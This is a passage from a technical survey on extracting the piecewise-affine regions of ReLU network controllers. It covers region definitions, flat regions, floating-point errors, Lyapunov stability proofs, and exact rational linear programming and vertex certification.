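| Convex region: a piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra with one law each | 4 | the area with output −y is not convex and needs two pieces |
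| Open connected region: a largest open connected set with one law | 3 | one for each law |
| Closed connected region: a largest closed connected set with one law and full dimension | 3 | one for each law, but the one with output 0 also includes the positive x-axis |
| Affine region: all inputs with one law, connected or not | 3 | one for each law |

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never increase going down this list. The first two definitions depend on the weights, while the other four depend only on the function.

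Extraction programs mostly produce proper activation regions, because an activation pattern directly gives the inequalities that define its region. Merging regions with the same law would make the extracted controller smaller, but the program must check how the regions touch. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero in the second and fourth quadrants, which meet only at the origin. One published algorithm merges regions with the same law whenever their closures touch. To obtain open connected regions, Stargalla and colleagues recommend merging only across a shared face of dimension d − 1.

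Finding the smallest list is also hard. For networks with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under each of the four function-based definitions. Checking whether two such networks compute the same function is therefore coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general test for whether a compressed network still matches the original.

*Hyperlyve* defines its regions as open connected regions, but its algorithm lists activation patterns. On the network above, the definition gives three regions and the algorithm should list five. The paper's published region counts are therefore counts of activation regions. The mismatch does not affect the stability tests, which need convex pieces with one law each.

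### Closed, open and half-open regions

Closed regions overlap on their boundaries, and a feasibility test with closed inequalities also accepts patterns whose regions are lower-dimensional. In the network above, all the biases are zero, so the origin satisfies the closed inequalities of every pattern. The test therefore accepts all 64 patterns of the six neurons, although only five have full-dimensional regions.

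Open regions do not overlap, but they exclude their boundaries. A lookup at a boundary point therefore finds no affine law, and a proof over the open regions omits that point. This can matter a great deal, because the equilibrium of a controlled system often lies on a boundary.

The half-open convention calls a neuron active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive if it is zero or negative. Every input then has exactly one pattern, so the activation regions cover the space without overlapping, but only if the flat ones are included. In the example, the neurons y and −y are both inactive on the x-axis, and only the two flat regions contain these inputs. A program that deletes the flat regions and keeps the strict inequalities of the others therefore assigns no affine law to inputs on the x-axis. After the deletion, it should make the strict inequalities of the remaining regions non-strict.

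### Why a decision tree has no gaps

At each node of a tree, the test t > 0 either succeeds or fails, so every input reaches exactly one leaf, even if rounding sometimes makes it the wrong one. To guarantee this, the code should use one comparison with an "else" branch, because separate tests for t > 0 and t ≤ 0 both fail if t is NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result such as 0/0.

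A tree can also drop flat branches without changing its output. Suppose the inputs reaching a node form a convex set P with an interior, and t is affine and not constant on P. If t is positive somewhere in P, it stays positive after a small step towards an interior point, so the active branch has full dimension. Similarly, if t is negative somewhere in P, the inactive branch has full dimension. A non-empty flat branch must therefore be the inactive one, with t = 0 throughout it. The tree can remove the test and send all of P to the active branch, because ReLU(t) = t = 0 on the flat part.

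### Why a list can drop flat regions

Let f be the real-valued function that the network computes on a domain D. Suppose that the closed regions C₁, …, C_k that the program keeps cover D, and that f equals an affine function ℓ_i on the interior of each C_i.

Take any x in C_i. Since C_i is convex and has an interior, some sequence of interior points x₁, x₂, … converges to x. Both f and ℓ_i are continuous, so

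f(x) = lim f(x_n) = lim ℓ_i(x_n) = ℓ_i(x).

Every kept region that contains x therefore gives the correct output, including at inputs that belonged to a deleted flat region.

If D is a box with an interior and the original list was complete, the covering condition holds automatically. If any inputs in D were missing from C₁, …, C_k, they would form a relatively open subset of D and so include a small ball. The deleted regions would have to fill that ball, which finitely many lower-dimensional sets cannot do. This proof does not justify deleting every region whose computed radius is below a threshold, because even a slab 10⁻⁷ wide can fill a small enough ball.

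### When deleting a flat region changes the result

The proof needs a continuous output, which a controller that chooses between discrete actions does not have. Suppose the output for "coast" is always 0 and the output for "push" is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The controller pushes at every x except 0, where the outputs tie. If the program breaks ties in favor of the first output, it coasts there. An extraction that deletes the lower-dimensional region x = 0 produces a controller that pushes even when the system is at its target.

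Checking the neighbouring regions does not reveal the problem, because the action in both is to push. A sound proof has to consider every action whose output equals the maximum, and it then holds for any tie-breaking rule. The same problem occurs when a controller acts only if its output exceeds a threshold. In the trees of Chang and colleagues, the last splits compare outputs, so a flat branch there is a tie, and removing it can change the action. Rounding also changes which inputs count as ties.

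Verifying a flat set of starting states, such as all those with zero velocity, causes a different problem. The kept regions still give the right output on this set, but its intersection with any region has radius zero, so a program that applies its radius test to these intersections would discard them all. The program should test closed feasibility instead, or measure the radius within the flat set.

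A march can also miss full-dimensional regions by stopping at a lower-dimensional one. In the network of Stargalla and colleagues, the region with x < 0 and y > 0 has the pattern (−,+,−) in the first layer and (+,+,−) in the second. Four neurons have boundaries that coincide with the facet y = 0, and flipping all four gives (−,−,+) and (−,−,−), a pattern that holds only on the x-axis. The correct neighbour has (−,−,+) in both layers. Flipping the four neurons leaves out the last one in the second layer because its pre-activation, ReLU(−y), is zero throughout the old region, so it has no boundary there to match. A march that stops when it finds radius zero misses every region below the x-axis.

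### Pre-activations that are zero on a whole region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm avoids this error by also recomputing neurons whose effective weights are zero. Such neurons need special treatment elsewhere too. For example, a second-layer neuron with no bias and pre-activation ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) computes x − y in the first quadrant, −y in the second, and x in the fourth. In the third quadrant, both terms are zero, so the effective weights and bias are all zero.

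The neuron's inequality there is 0 ≥ 0 if the neuron is labelled active and 0 ≤ 0 if it is labelled inactive. Both are always true, so two patterns describe the same quadrant. The neuron outputs zero either way, so the network's output is the same for both patterns. But the quadrant is listed twice, so on the square [−1, 1]² the areas of the listed regions add up to 5 instead of 4. If k neurons have zero pre-activation throughout a region, 2^k patterns describe it.

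When a neuron's effective weights are all zero, dividing its row by its length gives 0/0, which is NaN. Comparisons such as < and ≤ are false for NaN, so whether the program keeps the row depends on whether the programmer wrote the test as a condition for keeping it or for deleting it. The program can avoid both problems by adding no inequality for such a neuron and treating it as active only if its effective bias is positive.

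The rule works when a row vanishes because all the neurons feeding it are inactive, since floating point then gives exactly zero, but it can fail when non-zero terms cancel. Suppose four first-layer neurons all have pre-activation x + 3, and a second-layer neuron weights them by 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The exact sum is zero for every x. In double precision, adding from left to right gives an effective weight of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and an effective bias of zero. The division then turns this rounding error into the inequality x ≥ 0, which cuts the region x > −3 at a false boundary, x = 0. A program should estimate how much rounding error each row could contain, and use exact arithmetic when that error could account for the whole row.

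### How often a pre-activation is exactly zero

Theorems that hold for almost every network do not show how often exact zeros occur with stored weights. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) studies which storable parameter settings can lead to incorrect derivatives.

Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, measured how often pre-activations are exactly zero in practice. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so training software must assign one, usually 0. They computed gradients with the value set to 0 and again with it set to 1, which can give different results only if some pre-activation is exactly zero. In one single-precision training run on MNIST, the two versions were identical until step 65, then began to diverge when a first-layer neuron's pre-activation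 was exactly zero.

They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran the network with each set on the whole dataset. The gradients differed for at least one group of images in 100% of the draws at 16-bit precision, 40% at 32 bits and none at 64 bits. Wider and deeper networks had more zeros at 16 and 32 bits, but even the widest had none at 64 bits.

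With 60,000 images and roughly 1,000 hidden neurons, the 32-bit result corresponds to about one zero in 10⁸ pre-activations. This rough estimate omits zeros that do not affect the gradient. At that rate, a single-precision controller with 100 neurons running 100 times a second would produce an exact zero about every three hours. Bertoin and colleagues report that 0.0002% of the image groups were affected at 32 bits, which is inconsistent with the 40% figure. If 40% of the draws were affected, at least 0.0006% of the groups would be too, even with one image per group.

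These zeros come from rounding, but others come from the design and persist at higher precision. If two sensors output integers between −4,095 and 4,095, a neuron that computes their difference is exactly zero for one in 8,191 pairs of readings. If the first layer has no biases, all its pre-activations are zero when the system is at rest at the origin.

*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports something similar for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. Windows of uniform colour produce exact ties. In 64-bit experiments, ties occurred for every setting of the weights, but the choice between tied values changed the gradient only by rounding error. At 16 bits, the choice changed the gradient substantially for every setting. Double precision therefore makes accidental zeros very rare, but extraction must still handle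 the structural ones.

### Equilibria on region boundaries

A piecewise-affine Lyapunov function V has a vertex at the equilibrium, so its proof must cover at least one boundary point. *Hyperlyve* tests whether V decreases in the interior of each region and argues that the boundaries need no separate test. By continuity, V cannot increase at a boundary point, but it might stay constant. The paper rules this out by arguing that a trajectory with constant V would have to follow the boundaries along a path with corners, which is impossible in a smooth system.

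This argument fails in three dimensions, where a boundary is a flat surface that can contain a smooth circle. Let ‖x‖∞ be the largest absolute coordinate of x, and let V = ‖x‖∞ inside the cube ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1 and V = 2‖x‖∞ − 1 outside. The surface of the cube is then a boundary between regions. Take the system

ẋ = −(1 − w)x + w(−x₂, x₁, 0),

where w is 1 on the circle of radius 1/2 in the middle of the cube's top face and falls smoothly to 0 at a distance of 0.2 from it. Near the circle, V changes at the rate −(1 − w)x₃ inside the cube and twice that outside. Elsewhere the system is ẋ = −x. V therefore decreases in the interior of every region, and the origin is the only equilibrium, but a state that starts on the circle stays on it forever.

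Requiring V to decrease strictly on the closed regions, except at the equilibrium, fixes this problem. From any boundary point, a short enough step in the direction of motion stays within one closed region containing that point, so V decreases there too. *Hyperlyve*'s implementation nearly meets this requirement, because it searches for an upper bound strictly below zero and its linear programs use closed regions. It could not certify the example, because the maximum over a closed region is exactly zero.

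Rounding can also affect the vertex itself. *Hyperlyve* makes V(0) zero by subtracting its computed value from the output bias after each training step. In a deep network, V(0) may still be about 10⁻¹⁷ in exact arithmetic. Using V − V(0) is then enough, provided V is larger than V(0) at every other vertex. The program should identify the origin by the hyperplanes that meet there, because its computed coordinates may not be exactly zero.

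A ReLU controller adds another difficulty if the equilibrium lies on one of its region boundaries. The closed loop has no single linear approximation there, and checking the stability of each side separately is not enough. In 2006, Victoriano Carmona and colleagues showed that two stable linear systems joined continuously along a plane can form an unstable system in three dimensions. *Hyperlyve* assumes smooth dynamics, and its experiments use controllers with smooth tanh activations instead of ReLUs.

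### What an excluded neighbourhood leaves unproved

At the equilibrium the system does not move, so V has a rate of change of exactly zero. Any upper bound on that rate must be at least zero there, and numerical verifiers cannot exclude a single point. They leave out a small neighbourhood instead. *Hyperlyve* gives these sizes:

| Method | Excluded radius |
|---|---|
| *Hyperlyve* | 10⁻⁶ |
| FOSSIL | about 10⁻⁴ |
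| LyZNet | about 10⁻² |
| Li and colleagues | about 0.1, after rescaling |

FOSSIL's radius comes from the tolerance of its solver, dReal, which LyZNet also uses. *Hyperlyve* attributes its own smaller radius to the constant gradient of V in each region, which leaves only the system dynamics to bound. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN also certified several of the same functions with a radius of 10⁻⁶, so a radius this small does not require listing the regions.

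The proof shows that V decreases outside a neighbourhood of radius h. Suppose α‖x‖∞ ≤ V(x) ≤ β‖x‖∞ near the origin. Every trajectory that starts in a level set of V inside the domain then reaches the set V ≤ βh and stays there, so its distance from the equilibrium is eventually at most (β/α)h. If β/α = 50, this bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for h = 10⁻⁶ and 0.5 for h = 10⁻².

The proof shows that the state stays close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges there, as asymptotic stability requires. For example, a system in the plane could rotate at 0.1 radians per second while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate −r(r² − a²)/(r² + a²), with a = 10⁻⁷. The function V = max(|x|, |y|) then decreases everywhere outside a neighbourhood of radius 10⁻⁶, but the equilibrium is unstable and every other trajectory approaches a circle of radius 10⁻⁷. Such a small oscillation may not matter to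 an engineer.

A second, local proof can cover the region near the equilibrium. For smooth dynamics, let A be the matrix of the linear approximation at the equilibrium, and let K‖x‖² bound the approximation's error. If A is stable, the equation AᵀP + PA = −I has a positive definite solution P, and the function xᵀPx decreases wherever 0 < ‖x‖ < 1/(2K‖P‖). The two proofs together establish convergence if a level set of xᵀPx inside this ball contains the set V ≤ βh. With K = 10 and ‖P‖ = 5, the ball has radius 0.01, which is ample for h = 10⁻⁶ but not for h = 10⁻² and β/α = 50. LyZNet combines a quadratic Lyapunov function with a neural one, so its larger neighbourhood may already have a separate local proof.

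For a linear system with a ReLU controller, no approximation is necessary. Suppose the equilibrium is exact and every region of V and of the controller that meets the excluded box has the origin in its closure. The gradient of V is then constant along any ray from the origin within the box, and the velocity is proportional to the distance from the origin. So if V decreases on the surface of the box, it decreases everywhere inside except at the origin.

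## Extracting the partition in exact rational arithmetic

Symbolic perturbation, merging coincident hyperplanes and handling zero rows all require a program to recognise an exact zero, which floating-point arithmetic cannot do reliably. Rational arithmetic can, and it suits ReLU networks because every finite floating-point weight is already a fraction. An exact extractor reads the weights as fractions, composes the layers in integer arithmetic, solves each linear program over the rationals and stores the results without rounding.

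### Reading the weights from their bits

A single-precision weight is an integer of at most 24 bits times a power of two. Most software prints the single-precision number closest to one tenth as 0.1, but the stored value is 13421773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015. A program that reads "0.1" from a text file and converts it to 1/10 extracts the partition of a different network. Nine significant digits are enough to identify a single-precision number, but the program must still round the decimal back to single precision to recover the stored value.

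Reading constants as decimals instead of as their stored floating-point values can change the number of regions. Take three neurons with pre-activations x − 0.1, y − 0.2 and x + y − 0.3. With exact decimal constants, the lines where these are zero meet at one point and form six regions. In single precision, the stored constants are 13421773/2²⁷, 26843546/2²⁷ and 40265320/2²⁷. The first two add up to 40265319/2²⁷, so the third pre-activation is −2⁻²⁷ where the first two lines cross. The lines therefore enclose a small triangle, which is a seventh region with sign pattern (+,+,−). In double precision, the third pre-activation at the crossing is +2⁻⁵⁵, so the seventh region has pattern (−,−,+) instead.

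Exact software does not prevent this mistake. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes file readers for the mixed-integer solver SCIP that parse every coefficient as a rational number, so 0.1 becomes exactly 1/10. For a single-precision weight that prints as 0.1, the extraction program should write its exact value, 13421773/134217728.

*Alternating Minimization for Regression with Tropical Rational Functions* (2023) repeats an older method of rounding the weights to rational numbers and then clearing the denominators to get integer weights. The result can approximate the original network arbitrarily closely, which is enough for a theorem about which functions networks can represent. Stored floating-point weights are already rational, so rounding them is unnecessary and would break the exact match with the original network.

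### Including the normalisation steps

Many controllers normalise each input before the first layer, replacing x with (x − μ)/σ. The constants often appear as decimals in a script, but the program rounds them to the nearest floating-point numbers, so the extraction must use the rounded values. Dividing by σ gives a rational number whose denominator is usually not a power of two. The simplest approach is to extract the partition in the normalised coordinates and convert each inequality at the end, clearing its denominators once. If the software stores 1/σ and multiplies by it, the extraction should use the stored value.

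Batch normalisation is harder to convert. It replaces a value z with γ(z − m)/√(v + ε) + β, where everything except z is constant after training. The square root is usually irrational, so no rational partition matches the formula exactly. Deployment software often merges this step into the preceding layer's weights, and the engineer can then read the merged weights as fractions. If the device computes the formula itself, the extraction can replace s = 1/√(v + ε) with a nearby fraction s′. The output bound E should include the resulting change in the neuron's value, |γ||z − m||s′ − s|, which is negligible with a 100-bit fraction.

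### Composing and comparing in integers

Write the first layer's weights and biases over a common power of two, as M₁/2^k₁ and c₁/2^k₁, where M₁ and c₁ contain only integers. Write the second layer's weights as M₂/2^k₂ and its biases as c₂/2^(k₁+k₂). For an activation pattern with diagonal matrix D₁, the second layer's pre-activations satisfy

2^(k₁+k₂) z₂ = (M₂D₁M₁)x + (M₂D₁c₁ + c₂).

Everything on the right except x is an integer. Because the factor on the left is positive, it does not affect any sign, and the program can ignore it until it writes out the affine laws. Further layers work the same way. Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, and working over powers of two avoids the repeated reduction to lowest terms that makes general fractions slow.

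The program can then divide each row by the greatest common divisor of its entries. Two neurons have the same hyperplane exactly when their reduced rows are equal or differ only in sign, so a dictionary can find every coincident hyperplane. This grouping needs no tolerance and does not depend on the order of comparison.

The Chebyshev radius program needs a small change because it contains the length ‖a_i‖ of each row, which is generally an irrational square root. The largest-margin program has only rational coefficients and distinguishes regions, flat sets and empty sets equally well. If the engineer also wants a distance in the input space, replacing ‖a_i‖ in the Chebyshev program with the sum of the absolute values of the row's entries gives half the side of the largest axis-aligned cube that fits inside the region. For the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), this is exactly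 1/4. In the earlier slab example, an exact solver distinguishes the slab from its empty counterpart by the sign of the optimum.

The file should store each coefficient as an integer or a fraction. If the finished list is rounded to double precision, three hyperplanes that met at a point may stop doing so, and a program that later reads the file would then find a spurious region or lose a real one. Rounding does not open a gap between two neighbours that store the same reduced row, because the row rounds the same way for both.

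### How many bits the coefficients need

A product of two 24-bit integers has up to 48 bits, and a product of three has up to 72. Double precision holds 53 bits, so it can store any single product of two weights but not, in general, a product of three.

Real effective weights need more bits than this, for two reasons. An effective weight adds up one product for each active neuron in the previous layer, and a sum over 50 neurons can add 6 bits, so even a second-layer weight can need 54. The weights in a layer also differ in size. If the largest is about 2¹⁰ times the smallest, writing them over a common power of two takes 34-bit integers instead of 24-bit ones. With both effects, the coefficients of a network with 50 neurons per layer need up to

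- 34 bits in the first layer;
- 34 + 34 + 6 = 74 bits in the second;
- 74 + 34 + 6 = 114 bits in the third.

The bit length grows linearly with depth, which is manageable. With weights quantised to 8-bit integers, the coefficients would need only 8 + 8 + 8 + 12 = 36 bits after three layers, so double precision could hold them exactly.

### How many bits a vertex needs

In d dimensions a vertex v solves d equations, which one can write as Av = b with integer entries. By Cramer's rule each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants, and the denominator is always det A. Hadamard's inequality says that a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its rows. If every entry is at most 2^p in size, each row has length at most √d·2^p, so

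|det A| ≤ (√d·2^p)^d.

For a controller with four inputs and the 114-bit coefficients above, each row has length at most 2 × 2¹¹⁴ = 2¹¹⁵, so the determinant is at most 2⁴⁶⁰. If the constants in b are no larger than the other entries, the same bound applies to the numerators. Each coordinate is then a fraction whose numerator and denominator can each have up to 139 decimal digits. The four coordinates share a denominator, so a vertex takes up to about 290 bytes, compared with 32 bytes in double precision. A million vertices would take up to about 290 MB, which fits in a laptop's memory.

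The same bound limits how small a non-zero value can be. Substituting v into another neuron's integer row gives an integer divided by det A, so the result is either exactly zero or at least 2⁻⁴⁶⁰ in absolute value. A solver tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is about 2⁻³⁰, so it cannot always distinguish a non-zero value from zero, but a calculation with enough digits can.

### Solving linear programs exactly

The simplex algorithm moves from vertex to vertex while the objective improves. *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner, 2023) reports that running it entirely in fractions is prohibitively slow in many applications. Exact solvers therefore do most of the work in floating point and use fractions to check or correct the result.

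A basis, the set of constraints that hold with equality, determines a vertex, so the solver QSopt_ex runs a double-precision simplex method and keeps only the final basis. It then solves the corresponding equations in rational arithmetic and checks that the solution satisfies every constraint and is optimal. If the check fails, it repeats the simplex method with 128-bit numbers, and it increases the precision by half after each further failure. It also tightens the tolerances, for example from 10⁻⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at the first step. Often the first basis is already correct.

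SoPlex uses iterative refinement, which Ambros Gleixner, Daniel Steffy and Kati Wolter published for linear programs in 2016. For example, the double-precision solution of 3x = 1 is 6004799503160661/2⁵⁴. Multiplying this by 3 in exact arithmetic gives 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴, an error of 2⁻⁵⁴. Scaling the error up by 2⁵⁴ gives a new problem, 3y = 1. Solving this in double precision and adding y/2⁵⁴ to the first answer roughly doubles the number of correct digits. For a linear program, SoPlex applies the same correction to the constraints and the objective, and every simplex run stays in fast double precision.

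Refinement gives more and more digits of the solution but not an exact fraction. SoPlex can either guess the fraction from the digits or, like QSopt_ex, take the basis and solve its equations exactly. Identifying a fraction with a 460-bit denominator can require over 900 correct bits, so solving the equations is the better choice for a deep network. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (Gleixner and Steffy, 2019) reports that solving them was also faster than guessing the fraction in its experiments, and that the refinement methods solved more problems than QSopt_ex.

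The weakness of refinement is that it depends on the double-precision solver. That solver may stop on a nearly singular system, return a solution with large errors, or report that a feasible problem is infeasible. Eifler and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, so that SoPlex increases the precision whenever refinement fails. They tested this on problems where the first double-precision basis was not optimal:

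| Method | Solved, of 84 general problems | Solved, of 91 problems that arose inside SCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement alone | 44 | 26 |
| Higher precision alone | 79 | 91 |
| Combined | 79 | 91 |

On the 44 general problems that all three methods solved, the average time after the first run was 1.19 seconds for refinement, 1.78 for higher precision and 1.15 for the combination. The second set was chosen from problems that had caused trouble before, so its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary ones. But region tests close to zero are the sort of problem on which double precision fails, so an extraction should use the combined method or QSopt_ex. The largest-margin program also removes one source of failure. It always has a solution because t may be negative, so a report of infeasibility must be a numerical error.

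Until recently nobody had proved that raising the precision must eventually give the right basis. Eifler and colleagues point out that QSopt_ex shrinks its tolerances at the same rate as its rounding errors, whereas a proof would need the tolerances to shrink more slowly. A tolerance must stay above the rounding error but fall below the smallest non-zero value, such as the 2⁻⁴⁶⁰ in the example. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem some precision and tolerance make the floating-point simplex method take the same steps as the exact one. The proof requires the Bartels–Golub method of updating the equations between steps, so it does not directly apply to the many modern solvers that use the faster Forrest–Tomlin update.

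Casablanca and colleagues also let their algorithm stop early, once proven upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by at most a chosen δ. In a region test, the sign of the optimum matters more than its size. A positive lower bound proves that the region exists, and a negative upper bound proves that the set is empty. If the true optimum is zero, no positive δ is small enough to settle the question, so the program has to continue to an exact answer.

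### What exact solving costs

The newest broad measurements come from SCIP 10.0, which introduced an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs. The verifier MIPVerify uses such programs to test a property without listing regions. Exact SCIP mostly computes in floating point, rounding every result in a safe direction. It calls SoPlex or QSopt_ex when this gives no usable bound and at certain fixed points in the search.

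Hojny and colleagues ran SCIP's exact mode on a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit and three random seeds per problem. The exact mode solved 161 runs, floating-point SCIP restricted to the same features solved 235, and floating-point SCIP with all features solved 342. On the 153 runs that all three solved, the exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the restricted version and 6.8 times as long as the full version. Part of the slowdown comes from a larger search, because some shortcuts are not yet available in exact form.

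Region tests are much smaller than the problems in these benchmarks. With four inputs, the largest-margin program has five unknowns, so checking a basis requires solving five equations and substituting the solution into the remaining rows. For a network with 100 neurons, this takes roughly 500 multiplications of integers with a few hundred bits, and a modern processor can do thousands of these in a millisecond. The slow rational calculations that Eifler and colleagues describe as a bottleneck involve far larger systems. For a small controller, the total running time probably depends more on the number of linear programs than on the extra time needed to make each one exact.

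### Listing vertices and testing strict inequalities

Some proofs need the vertices of each region, for example to find the largest value of an affine function on it. Two established methods compute them, and both have implementations in rational arithmetic. One is the double description method, implemented in the library cddlib. It adds the inequalities one at a time and updates the list of vertices after each, but the intermediate polyhedra can have far more vertices than the final one.

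The library lrslib uses reverse search, which starts from one vertex and follows the steps of the simplex method backwards until it has visited every basis. Reverse search needs almost no memory and is easy to run in parallel. In general position each vertex has one basis, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of vertices. A degenerate vertex has many bases, and lrslib limits their number by symbolic perturbation. Exact arithmetic gives the right answer at such a vertex, but the enumeration can still be slow. The ten-dimensional cross-polytope, a generalisation of the octahedron, has only 20 vertices but more than seven million of these bases. In a test in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026), lrslib took 71 minutes to list them.

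A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether any input satisfies a formula that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". These solvers use rational arithmetic and handle strict inequalities by adding a symbolic infinitesimal. After removing neurons whose effective weights are all zero, an engineer can therefore ask for an input where every remaining pre-activation has the required strict sign. If the solver finds one, the region has an interior. The solver can also treat the whole network as one formula, though the number of cases may then grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

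### Extractors with rational output

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an extraction algorithm whose regions and affine laws have rational coefficients by definition. The networks take inputs between 0 and 1, use ReLUs in the hidden layers, and clip each output to the same range. The algorithm works through the layers recursively, adding a "≤ 0" or "≥ 0" inequality for each hidden neuron and splitting each output neuron into three cases (below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1). Without pruning, a network with N hidden neurons and one output would give 3 × 2^N candidate regions. The improved version solves linear programs to skip empty sets and neurons whose hyperplane misses the input cube.

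They then look for a formula that replaces the list. Let p_i be the affine law on region Ω_i. The list has the "lattice property" if for any two regions Ω_i and Ω_j some law p_k satisfies p_i ≥ p_k on Ω_i and p_k ≥ p_j on Ω_j. In that case the network's output is

f(x) = max over j of min{p_k(x) : p_k ≥ p_j on Ω_j}.

A controller in this form does not have to look up which region an input is in, so rounding cannot make an input near a facet fail the tests for both neighboring regions. Of 1,100 randomly generated networks, all but one had the lattice property. The exception had 91 regions, and splitting some of them would give it the property.

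The largest list, with 1,852 regions, came from a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons. When the 50 neurons were arranged in ten layers of five, the maximum was 228. These counts may include flat sets, because the algorithm keeps every nonempty set. Preto and Finger describe each weight as the sum of a number from {−1, 0, 1} and a number from {0, 1}, which leaves only four possible values and makes parallel and concurrent hyperplanes common. Their correctness theorem still holds, since flat sets have the right laws and do not overlap the interior of any region. Preto and Finger do not say whether their linear programs used rational arithmetic. With a floating-point solver, the output would have rational coefficients but could lack a region.

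Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, start from an algebraic form of the network. Every ReLU network is a difference of two maxima of affine functions. For example, the three-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) equals

max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x + y − 1).

Choosing one term from each maximum gives 4 × 2 = 8 candidate polyhedra, of which seven have an interior, matching the network's seven regions. The algorithm discards lower-dimensional candidates and merges touching polyhedra on which the network computes the same affine function, so it can count fewer regions than there are activation patterns. In max(0, x, 2x), the term x is redundant because it is largest only at x = 0. Lezeau and colleagues implemented the method in TropicalNN.jl, a library that uses the computer algebra system OSCAR.

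### Formally certified vertex sets

A program that uses exact arithmetic can still have bugs. To catch the resulting errors in vertex lists, Allamigeon and colleagues use a checker written in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies mathematical proofs mechanically. The program lrslib computes the list, and the checker then tests whether any vertex is missing.

The test checks directions instead of points. A bounded polyhedron has a farthest vertex in every direction, so a list of its vertices is complete exactly when each direction has a farthest vertex in the list. For the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the outward normals (−1,0), (0,−1) and (1,1) divide the plane of directions into three sectors, one for each corner. If (1,0) is missing from the list, the directions between (0,−1) and (1,1) have no farthest vertex in the list.

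To check coverage in any dimension, the certificate divides the sectors into simple cones. The checker then confirms that every boundary face belongs to an even number of cones and that one chosen direction lies in an odd number of them. Moving from that direction to another changes the number of covering cones by an even amount at each face crossed, so the number stays odd and is never zero. In the triangle with the missing corner, the rays (0,−1) and (1,1) each belong to only one cone, so the checker rejects the list. Most of this work is counting, and exact arithmetic is needed mainly to confirm that each listed point satisfies the inequalities.

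The largest tests with complicated coefficients were a 20-dimensional polytope with 40 inequalities and 36,425 vertices, and a 23-dimensional one with 46 inequalities and 73,224 vertices. Lrslib listed their vertices in 11 and 15 seconds, respectively. A compiled version of the checker took about 2 and 3 seconds, while running it inside Rocq took 70 and 160 seconds, including a check of the edges. The method also handled a 22-dimensional cube with about 4.2 million vertices. A region of a controller with four to eight inputs is usually much smaller than these.

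The formal proof is incomplete because it still assumes the theorem about odd coverage in Rocq, which Allamigeon and colleagues prove on paper. The checker also certifies only one polyhedron at a time. It can prove that a region has an interior and that its list of corners is complete, which makes the corner tests for a Lyapunov function reliable, but it does not show that the regions together cover the input box.

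### What remains after an exact extraction

With exact arithmetic, the published completeness proofs for facet marching apply as written, provided the program sets its radius threshold to zero and recomputes the activation of coincident neurons. The program can decide exactly whether a facet is redundant or whether three lines meet at a point. If two programs use the same definition of a region but report different counts, at least one of them contains an error, because rounding cannot explain the difference.

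Extracting the partition exactly does not bring it closer to the running network, so the output bound E is as necessary as it is after a floating-point extraction.

An exact partition can contain regions with no floating-point inputs in their interiors. In the example with three decimal constants, the triangle near (0.1, 0.2) has sides of length 2⁻²⁷ along the axes, which is the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.1. No single-precision input lies strictly inside it. Deleting the triangle does not affect a controller with single-precision inputs, but a proof about real-valued states must still cover it.

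## Certifying an extraction computed in floating point

An extraction can give an exact result without running entirely in exact arithmetic. A fast floating-point solver computes a candidate answer to each linear program, and a small separate program checks it using fractions. The check takes only a few sums of products, while finding an answer can take many simplex steps. If the check fails, the extraction passes that linear program to an exact solver. Errors in the floating-point solver therefore slow the extraction without putting mistakes into the partition.

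### Evidence for a region and evidence against one

To keep a region, the extraction needs one point that satisfies every inequality strictly. The centre that the solver returns usually does, and its floating-point coordinates are fractions that exact arithmetic can use unchanged. The checker doesn't need the extracted inequalities, because it can run the network at this point in exact arithmetic and read off the activation pattern. If no pre-activation is zero, all of them keep their signs in a small ball around the point, so the pattern has a region. If a neuron's pre-activation is zero there, the checker has to confirm that the neuron's effective weights and bias are all zero.

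To prune a branch, the extraction needs a proof that no such point exists. Let the branch's inequalities be a_i·x ≤ b_i. A Farkas certificate consists of non-negative multipliers λ_i for which

Σ λ_i a_i = 0 and Σ λ_i b_i < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its λ_i and adding the results gives 0 ≤ Σ λ_i b_i, which is false, so the set is empty. By Farkas' lemma, every empty set of this kind has such multipliers.

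A flat set is not empty, so it has no Farkas certificate. But nonnegative multipliers, not all zero, with Σ λ_i a_i = 0 and Σ λ_i b_i = 0 prove that the set has no interior, because a point that satisfied every inequality strictly would give 0 < 0. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) state this result for mixtures of strict and non-strict inequalities and use the theorem prover Imandra to verify the direction that a checker relies on.

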